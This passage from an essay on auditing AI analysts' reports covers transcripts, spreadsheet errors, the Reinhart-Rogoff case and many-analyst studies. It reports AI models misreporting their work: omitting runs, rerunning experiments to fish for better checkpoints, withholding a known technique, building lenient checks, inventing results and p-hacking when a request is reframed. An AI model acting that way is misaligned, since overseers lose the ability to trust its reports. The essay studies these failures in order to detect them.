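Each of those scores could have come from a real run, so tracing them from the write-up back to the files would have found no errors. Owen and Bye found the problem by reading about the runs that the models had barely mentioned or left out.

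Papers written by people often fail comparable checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier project that recomputed about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Huxiu's Chinese article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers") describes an attempt to rerun the most highly selected papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Of 105 completed attempts, only 34 reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims, and eight reproduced more than 80%. Many of these failures were due to missing files and broken code, so they don't show that the claims were false. The median cost of a full rerun was about $8,900, eight times what FARS spent on writing a paper. Reading a transcript is usually far cheaper than repeating the work, which is a good reason to insist on having one.

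### Mistake, training or deception

An AI analyst may overstate its work because it made a mistake, because its training rewarded persuasive writing, or because it set out to deceive. The evidence for each explanation is different.

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but mistakenly left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completion checker from the same incomplete list. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, and the agent relied on this in its later reviews. All of this could have happened without any intention to mislead. In 58 of the 64 transcripts that Lee and colleagues inspected by hand, agents were similarly lenient in checking their own work.

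The benchmark's rules also suggest that most of the mismatches were probably not deliberate lies. Agents knew in advance that every number had to trace to a log, and they had to submit the logs. Anyone who checked could see that a report of 400 rounds didn't match a log of 320.

Training could produce overstatement even when the model makes no careless error and has no intent to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. If evaluators can't tell whether an analysis is right, they can reward only how right it looks. *Phantom Evidence* argues that such training pushes models towards looking good to an evaluator, and that nothing keeps the output accurate unless developers build verification into the training.

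*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by comparing a model before and after RLHF on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Training made the model better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer, but not better at the tasks. The evaluators also accepted more of its wrong answers.

That result is two years old, and findings about language models date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests of 50 well-known claims on 20 models and found that 44% no longer held, including six of eleven about flattery and deception. Newer models rarely invent citations, for instance, or give up a correct answer when challenged, but their tendency to praise whatever a user prefers has grown stronger. The 2024 effect may therefore be larger or smaller in current models,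 though the incentive remains wherever people reward a write-up they can't check. Training on problems with checkable answers would weaken that incentive for the answers, but perhaps not for the prose around them.

A false or flattering statement is deceptive only if the model had information that contradicted the impression it gave. Epoch AI's transcripts contain evidence of such information. Both models noted that repeating the runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, searched the code for the name of the human technique but didn't mention the technique in its write-up. Owen and Bye still leave open whether the first two models were cheating, confused or incoherent. A remark early in a long run shows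 that the model produced the relevant thought, but not that the thought influenced the final draft.

An official who finds several mismatches can check whether they all favour the programme. Careless errors should sometimes make it look worse than it was, so if every error makes it look better, carelessness alone probably doesn't explain them. This pattern can't show whether the AI analyst intended to flatter the programme or was trained into a habit of flattery. The official can reject a number without settling the motive. But a misplaced figure may need only a correction, while an omission that the AI analyst had discussed in the transcript is a reason to trace many more of its claims.

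### Polish as a sign of effort

Overseers rarely had transcripts in the past and often relied on how careful a report looked. *Phantom Evidence* explains why this worked at all. A convincing report was hard to produce, so people without sound work behind them produced fewer of them. The argument uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of a convincing report if the claim is true ÷ chance of a convincing report if it is false)

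Suppose analysts with a true claim produce a convincing report 90% of the time, and analysts with a false one do so only 2% of the time. A convincing report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 45. If AI lets anyone produce a convincing report 90% of the time, the multiplier falls to 1, and a convincing report is no longer evidence that the claim is true.

Unreported attempts have a similar effect. An analyst might make 20 independent attempts to support a false claim, each with the same 2% chance of being convincing, and show only the best. The chance that at least one is convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so the multiplier can be no higher than about 3. The repeated runs in Epoch AI's experiment therefore matter even though each one was real.

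*Phantom Evidence* adds that polishing a report can't create evidence. Once the labour office has collected its wage records, rewriting the report can only preserve or lose the information they contain about whether the course worked. Clear writing still matters on this account, because a muddled report can lose much of that information.

Poor writing was never a reliable sign of poor work, however. Many careful analysts write badly or in a second language, and fluent writers could always dress up weak results. Writing quality may still have been a correct guide more often than not before AI. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) examined a large collection of preprints. More complex prose went with a better chance of later publication among manuscripts written without AI, but with a lower chance among those written with it. Publication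 is an imperfect measure of quality, and the prose itself may have swayed editors, but the result is consistent with writing having been a weak sign of quality that no longer works when AI is used.

The FARS reviews suggest that presentation is still some guide to a paper's quality. Its correlation with the overall rating was 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same reviewer gave all four scores, though, and may have raised all of them for a paper they liked. Presentation also had the highest average of the three, at 2.46 out of 4, while soundness averaged 2.15, so an overseer who judged these papers by their presentation would have overrated them.

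Losing good prose as a sign of careful work also means that careful analysts who write poorly are no longer penalized, provided overseers look at something else. A traceable number is better evidence than a well-written paragraph because an analyst who never ran the test can't easily supply its output. Someone could forge a log, but not if the control program writes it and the AI analyst can't edit it.

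### When a faithful report describes a bad analysis

A complete match between report and transcript shows that the AI analyst did the work it described, but it may still have chosen the wrong analysis. If the trainees were recovering from a lost job, every figure in the training report could match the run that produced it and the course could still have had no effect.

In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 21 papers passed the integrity check, but none met the scientists' standard for a successful follow-up. Some agents were open about falling short. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a required target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it carried over. It then wrote the paper around these results instead of going back to improve the method, so the report was faithful even though the project was unsuccessful.

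Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents handled the engineering, but the authors rejected both studies. The weaknesses included poor judgement about what is worth publishing, unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design and a failure to back out of dead ends. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. The researchers call the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and two projects are a small sample. Still, a report can match the transcript exactly even when the work has all of these weaknesses.

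The record may also be incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as a dated plan or logs of individual runs. An analyst may compute a number correctly and never save it, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues declined to call their six missing numbers fabricated. An overseer who wants to trace claims has to ask for the records before the work starts.

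Even a complete record preserves any errors in the code. If one line divides the total cost by 1,500 trainees instead of 1,200, the output, the log and the report will all show the same wrong figure.

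## Checking the calculations: lessons from spreadsheets

If the cost calculation uses a wrong divisor, the report still matches the transcript, so the official has to check the arithmetic itself. Researchers have studied such errors in spreadsheets for almost forty years. One wrong cell can change every figure that depends on it. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that a faulty spreadsheet usually just displays a wrong number, rather than crashing as a faulty program often does.

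### How often spreadsheets are wrong

In 1987, Brown and Gould published an experiment in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet builders each made three spreadsheets from written problems. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, reports that 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors and that every builder made at least one. On average, the builders rated themselves "quite confident" that their work was accurate, but that was only four on a five-point scale, so it's hard to say how overconfident they were.

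Close inspections usually find errors in spreadsheets in everyday use. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected 85 inspections that took several days each, most of them by commercial auditing firms, and the inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Narrower audits find fewer errors. One British tax audit, listed by Panko (2000) in *Spreadsheet Errors*, counted only errors large enough to require more tax and found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets.

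The cell error rate is the share of cells in which an error originates, excluding cells that are wrong only because they depend on a faulty one. It averaged 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in Panko's 2016 review, and ranged from 1.2% to 2.5% in three working spreadsheets. Large collections of software inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. People seem to make mistakes at about this rate whenever they write detailed instructions, so moving an analysis from a spreadsheet into code wouldn't solve the problem.

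### Panko's two experiments

To measure overconfidence directly, Panko asked 80 business students to build a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 in groups of three. Afterwards, they estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error.

| | Average estimated chance of an error | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|
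| Working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right working alone, well over half raised their hands. Working in threes greatly reduced errors but barely changed the estimates, so the groups were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer mistakes. The 27% is a rough figure because it represents four faulty spreadsheets from only 15 groups.

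Panko's second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, a harder version of the income forecast and a bid for building a wall. Before they began, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the forecast and 40% on the wall bid. The other 27 received no warning.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
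| Estimated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Students with both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning made students less confident before they started, but the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant after they had built the spreadsheets. More of the warned students got both spreadsheets right. Panko reports a p-value of 0.040 for this difference, using a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the improvement in accuracy is promising but uncertain. On the harder task, unwarned students put their chance of making an error at 30%, and 85% made one. Warned students put it at 52%, and 68% made one, so the gap between their estimated and actual error rates was smaller.

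Across the whole sample, confidence rose during building, as the builders' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% to 38%. Panko had predicted this, reasoning that people catch some mistakes as they work and take this as a sign of skill, without knowing how many they have missed. Like the users of what-if tools, the builders gained confidence from working with the model.

Readers can be overconfident too. Panko describes a 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people judged spreadsheets that varied in length and formatting quality. They had substantially more confidence in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any other, although a longer spreadsheet gives its builder more chances to make a mistake.

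### The chance of at least one error

Suppose each formula has a probability e of being wrong. It is right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, all n formulas are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 100 formulas, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Small error rates add up quickly:

| Formulas | e = 0.5% | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
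|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 500 | 92% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

People rarely make this calculation. In the warning experiment, students estimated, on average, a 12.5% chance of an error in a single cell. The model solution to the forecast had 42 cells, so their estimate implied a 99.6% chance of at least one error, far higher than the chance they gave for the whole spreadsheet.

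In practice, errors are not independent. A builder who copies one formula into ten cells usually gets all ten right or all ten wrong. If the 100 formulas consist of ten such blocks, the chance of any error falls from 63% to about 10%, although the average number of wrong cells is still one. For this reason, *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) counts only formulas that are not copies. Errors also cluster by builder. If half of builders never made mistakes and the other half made them in 2% of formulas, the average rate would still be 1%, but only 43% of spreadsheets with 100 formulas would contain an error.

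The wall task allows a rough test of the formula. Its model solution had 25 cells, and in an earlier study 102 undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells. If those errors were independent, about 43% of the spreadsheets would have been wrong, but only 35% were. The difference could arise because errors clustered in some spreadsheets, or by chance.

Many spreadsheet errors don't change the result. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) inspected 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspicious cell with the developer. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the spreadsheets. Forty-seven of the errors changed no result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Only 19 were known to have changed the affected figure by 10% or more, but the largest error exceeded $100 million.

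If one error in six is that large, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas and a 1% error rate has about a 15% chance of containing an error that large, compared with a 63% chance of containing an error of any size. This assumes that the 25 spreadsheets, which came from volunteers, are typical. One small consulting firm's five spreadsheets had no errors, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were complicated and prone to error. Powell and colleagues saw no sign that organisations took more care when more money was at stake.

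Whether an error matters also depends on the decision. If the AI analyst did divide by 1,500 trainees instead of 1,200, the true cost would be $5,375 per trainee, and the five-year return would fall from $2.22 to $1.78 per dollar. The mistake would be serious, but it wouldn't by itself change the decision to renew.

### A missing five rows

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of government debt. They reported that from 1946 to 2009, average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of annual output, and −0.1% when it was higher. Leading politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for cutting public debt. In 2013 the US House of Representatives passed a budget plan that cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects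 growth.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report that they couldn't reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the public data. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Herndon and colleagues also objected to two deliberate choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. As a result, New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its output shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, when growth averaged 2.4%.

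| Features of the 2010 calculation kept | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A copying error accounts for the last step to −0.1%. Each of the three features lowers the average by only 0.3 points on its own, so a reviewer who tested them one at a time might have judged them all minor. But omitting the years left New Zealand with a single, very bad year, and equal weighting made that year an eighth of the average. Together, these two choices lowered the average by 1.9 points.

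In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) confirmed the spreadsheet error. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they wrote that it had slipped in "despite our best efforts to be consistently careful". Correcting it raised their figure only to 0.3%. When they included more of New Zealand's post-war years, they got 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they used for that country's output. They still weighted countries equally. Weighting by years isn't obviously right either, because 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge.

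The missing rows are the best-known part of this episode, but the disputed choices changed the result far more. Someone checking each formula against its purpose would have found the missing rows but could have approved the weighting, because the weighting formulas did what Reinhart and Rogoff intended.

### Spreadsheets built by AI

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks. For each task, the agent gets instructions and input figures and must build the whole model. The hardest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and fail very few of about 100 other criteria. Some of these cover layout and readability, such as whether numbers are right-aligned.

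The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex program, passed 16% of the tasks. This pass rate is much lower than the share of workbooks with correct answers. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hard ones. Top agents solved most of the easy tasks. Poeltl and colleagues give no human results, so these figures don't show whether a person would do better.

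One task asks for a day-by-day forecast of a company's accounts over ten years and the answers to 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all of them correctly. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in its spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet broke when key inputs changed substantially. These flaws might not matter for a single valuation, but they would for a labour office that wanted to rerun its forecast every year.

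Poeltl and colleagues also examined why the answers were wrong. Among the 12 frontier agents, which ran Claude or GPT models, 85% of faulty attempts came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet model. For the eight agents running other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The frontier agents made far fewer construction errors, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgement.

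Some agents misread a task about fortnightly pay and paid the full monthly salary twice a month. In another case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. A workbook can contain mistakes like these even if its arithmetic is perfect. People make similar errors. In 44 spreadsheets built by students, Aurigemma and Panko classed 84% of the errors as planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong entry in mind, rather than slips in typing the right one.

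The agents also added checks, some of which looked more rigorous than they were. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Grok 4.6 built a warning indicator that counted cells containing the word "FAIL". It ignored cells showing a calculation error, so it could display "OK" when a check had broken. An official should read the formula behind an "OK" before relying on it.

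### Four checks and what they catch

| Check | Example from the training report | Can it catch errors of judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-by-cell inspection | Read every formula behind the $4,300 and find the division by 1,500. | Sometimes, if the inspectors know what the office asked for |
| Independent rebuilding | Have another analyst calculate the return from the original request and data, without seeing the existing model. | Often, unless both analysts make the same error |
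| Extreme inputs | Set the wage gain to zero. The return should also be zero. | Only if the error produces an absurd result |
| Totals that must agree | Multiply $4,300 by 1,200 trainees to get $5.16 million, then compare it with the $6.45 million in the accounts. | Rarely |

Cell-by-cell inspection has the most evidence supporting it. In an experiment that Panko describes in the 2016 review, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. Inspection is slow. Panko recommends sessions of about an hour, and the software research behind that advice suggests covering no more than 100 lines per session. Commercial inspections of whole spreadsheets take from 25 hours to several hundred.

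Automatic error checkers take much less work than human inspection, but a clean result from one is weak evidence that a spreadsheet is right. The two checkers that Aurigemma and Panko tested usefully flagged errors in only five of 970 opportunities, while people who inspected the same spreadsheets found 56% of the errors. Those two checkers were older programs, and a different study of spreadsheets in real use found most of its errors with software, though its inspectors spent only about three hours on each spreadsheet.

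Inspectors find some kinds of error much more easily than others. Panko gives detection rates of roughly 85% to 99% for slips such as mistyping or selecting the wrong cell, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the design of the whole model, such as a missing factor, which has no cell for the inspector to examine. The official is more likely to notice a missing factor after using the original request to list what the model should contain, before opening the spreadsheet.

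Rebuilding a calculation can reveal a missing factor because the second analyst may include it. The second analyst must work from the original request, since starting from the existing formulas would carry over their mistakes. Agreement between AI analysts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistake. In the ten-year forecasting task, seven agents misread the question in the same way and reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of a movement of 26.4 million. A rebuild by someone who knows what the office meant would therefore be a better test than another run of the same model.

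Testing extreme inputs and checking that totals match takes minutes rather than days. Changing an input reveals formulas overwritten with a fixed number, because the result doesn't change when it should. It can also reveal a missing limit. One agent in Poeltl and colleagues' test let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

A matching total is useful only if it comes from outside the calculation being checked. Reinhart and Rogoff's list had 20 countries, so counting the rows in each average would have shown that five were missing. Looking over the results for reasonableness is a much weaker check, as Panko warned in 2000. For example, a return of $2.22 looks as reasonable as one of $1.78.

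Even an independent rebuild can miss an assumption that both analysts share, such as the choice of comparison group.

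## Checking the choice of method: regression software and AI analysts

Checking every formula can confirm that the AI analyst's regression gives $1,912, but it can't show the official whether an equally reasonable regression would have given $400, or how many regressions the AI analyst considered before choosing this one. Economists worried about this freedom to choose decades before AI.

### Many regressions, one result

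In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer described colleagues at computer terminals fitting "perhaps thousands" of statistical models and reporting the one or few they liked. Using data on murder in US states, he showed that executions appeared either to prevent murders or to add to them, depending on which variables an analyst believed belonged in the regression.

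Suppose the training programme had no effect and an analyst ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one appeared, the analyst could report it and leave out the other tests.

The 64% figure is too high for most real searches because it assumes that the specifications are independent, which they rarely are. Twenty regressions on the same people's wages share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. If they formed four independent groups of five, with complete agreement inside each group, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

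The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the problem can arise even when an analyst runs a single test. The AI analyst might look over the wage records, notice that women gained more than men, and test the programme's effect on women only. If men had gained more, it would have tested men. The transcript would show only one test, but the p-value would be too small, because its calculation assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Counting the runs in a transcript can therefore miss this kind of choice, although it catches a deliberate search.

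### Teams given the same data

Several research groups have measured how much the choice of method matters by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In the best-known project, published by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in 2018, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026). The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences.

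Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organizers recorded the teams' choices in detail, but according to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

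In that project, teams' results had little connection with their beliefs about the hypothesis, but may have had more with their politics. A later reanalysis compared 42 teams by their stance on immigration. Teams in favour of immigration tended to report that it raised support for welfare, and teams against it tended to report the opposite. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the average gap at 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

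Albert Menkveld and colleagues asked 164 teams of finance researchers to test the same hypotheses on the same trading data, and published the results in 2024 as *Nonstandard Errors*. The title refers to how much an estimate varies between analysts, whereas a standard error measures how much it would vary between samples. The variation between analysts was sizeable, though smaller among the more reproducible and more highly rated analyses. Feedback from peers reduced it, and the participants underestimated how large it was.

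A made-up calculation shows what underestimating the variation between analysts could mean for the labour office. The interval in the training report, from $462 to $3,362, implies a standard error of about $740. Suppose the estimates of competent analysts using the same records would also vary with a standard deviation of $740. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard error is √2 times as large, and the interval widens to about −$140 to $3,960, which includes zero even though nobody has found a mistake in the report.

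### Better research designs

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied to Leamer in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that economics had become more credible since 1983, chiefly because economists had adopted better research designs, such as randomized experiments and regression discontinuity. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. If the labour office had given places to everyone who scored at least 60 on an entrance test, it could have compared people who scored 61 with people who scored 59. A lottery or a cut-off supplies the comparison group, so analysts have fewer choices to make, and the remaining choices usually matter less.

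Here a more demanding method did make conclusions more likely to be right, but the benefit depends on the design. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes collected more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals and looked for signs of selective reporting, such as a surplus of results that only just reach statistical significance. Randomized experiments and regression discontinuity showed the least evidence of it. Instrumental variables, a method that relies on some outside influence on who gets treated, such as the distance from a person's home to the training centre, showed the most. Difference-in-differences, which the training report uses, also showed a problem, though a smaller one. Such a surplus can come from authors choosing among specifications or from journals choosing among papers, and it doesn't show that any particular result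 is false.

AI analysts have since made it practical to check a whole field by multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible specifications and reports the whole spread of results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to run 62,409 specifications across 324 papers. The median paper involved 26 choices. For papers that claimed an effect in a given direction, an average of 25% of specifications kept that direction and had a p-value below 0.10. Regression-discontinuity claims did better than difference-in-differences claims by 25 percentage points, consistent with the findings of Brodeur, Cook and Heyes.

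The 25% average doesn't mean that three quarters of the claims are false. The agents usually had to rebuild the data themselves, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates even when they followed the papers' own methods. Among the claims they did reproduce, the average rose to 41%. Gao and Xiao also note that a true effect can lose significance under a specification that adds noise or measures something slightly different, so a credible study's findings shouldn't have to hold under every variation. For an overseer, a more useful result is that a single choice decided the outcome for 16% of the directional claims, which held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

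### Whether regression software raised confidence

None of these studies compared analysts with and without regression software, so they can't show that the software raised anyone's confidence. Most didn't measure confidence. The studies do show that when regressions are easy to run, results can look firmer than they are.

Leamer, however, wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously", which suggests that economists had responded to regressions becoming easy to run by discounting one another's work. The Menkveld project comes closest to evidence of overconfidence, because its participants expected their results to agree more than they did. But every team used software, and researchers working by hand might have underestimated their disagreements too.

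An official who treats a p-value picked from 20 attempts as if it came from a single attempt will be too confident, but the many-team projects don't show how often officials do that.

### Almost 5,000 AI analysts

Projects with human teams take months or years to organize. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI analysts and ran them 4,946 times on three datasets. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the AI analysts tested whether the assistance made tasks take longer. The third came from a long-running survey of American voters, and they tested whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news.

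Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models as AI analysts. They fixed the quantity to estimate so that the analysts couldn't disagree simply because they were measuring different things. They also gave each analyst one of five personas, which differed only in the prompt.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
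| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively and present the most supportive defensible specification | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the overriding goal and no mention of this in the report | 57% |

The audit was necessary because some AI analysts in the pilot runs had invented their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each full transcript, scored the analysis on 13 criteria, such as whether the uncertainty was properly calculated, and decided whether it passed. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

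Results still differed among the runs that passed. On the voter survey, estimates ranged from negative to positive because of ordinary decisions, such as how many variables to control for and whether to pool several election years. This happened even without instructions to cheat. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found variation even when they repeated the same request to the same model. They made 480 attempts at one task with Canadian government records. Most of the differences began in data preparation, for example in how the code sorted records or treated missing values, and a few attempts would have led to a different conclusion from the rest.

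The personas affected the results much more. The AI analysts declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. The audit rejected a larger share of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

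Those are the two most extreme personas, and one of them was told to find support by almost any means. The negative and positive personas expressed only an expectation, and the gap between them was modest. An official who mentions that the office hopes to renew the programme is closer to the positive persona than to either of the confirmation-seeking ones.

The auditor was the same model as one of the analysts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose runs failed the audit least often, at 18%, against 26% to 48% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst of the four, or the auditor may have been lenient towards methods it would have chosen itself. The auditor also did not have the true answers, so it could judge only whether an analysis was defensible. It passed some reports in which the direction of the effect was mixed up. Bertran and colleagues corrected these with a simple program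 that compared signs.

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card project and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. Much of the disagreement between analysts therefore seems to come from unwritten decisions, and a more detailed plan can remove it.

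### How a request changes the result

Samuel Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, would p-hack, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Across 640 sessions, the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarize the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers described the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

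A similar pattern has appeared at Meta, where an AI agent helps staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the agent recommended p-hacking "in a number of sessions", for example by removing days with unfavourable results. Some employees had asked whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether there was a valid reason to drop a particular date. Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions were affected. Randomizing a test doesn't fully protect against p-hacking, because the analyst can still choose which days to count.

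The wording of a request can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the immigration question from the 73-team project. Claude Code averaged 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. With a neutral prompt, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. With a prompt to select supportive results, 90% did, although the estimates hardly changed. In the neutral runs, Claude Code had used a rule to decide whether the estimates supported the hypothesis, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. It left out the rule under the new prompt.

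Researchers disagree about whether merely giving an AI analyst a belief changes its results much. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving AI agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues gave AI analysts opposing beliefs on four topics, including immigration and whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two sides reached different results on every topic. On the same immigration question that Alizadeh and colleagues studied, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human researchers.

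The two studies may disagree because they were set up differently. In Miao and colleagues' study, each AI analyst fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and then had to choose one of the 100 to report. The two sides barely differed in the first round. The gap grew as each analyst used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when it chose which result to report. The AI analysts in the other study based their verdicts on a whole set of estimates, so they had less opportunity to select the one they preferred. The two studies also used different models, which could matter just as much.

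The drift is visible in the logs, where two AI analysts obtained nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to control for them. Either response could be right, and controlling for such differences is often an improvement, but these AI analysts were more willing to look for improvements when the result contradicted their beliefs.

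Reviewers who examined the final analyses one at a time could not have detected this. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them, and a majority of a panel of human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. Both had only a summary of the chosen method, about as detailed as one in a published paper.

Asking for harsh criticism instead doesn't solve the problem. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions. When the data contained a real effect and they asked for brutal criticism, an AI judge found that 29 of 30 responses misrepresented the result by casting doubt on it, compared with none of 30 under a neutral prompt. The model cited weaknesses such as the sample size, and a reader could easily mistake these objections for rigor.

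### Rerunning the analysis and reporting the spread

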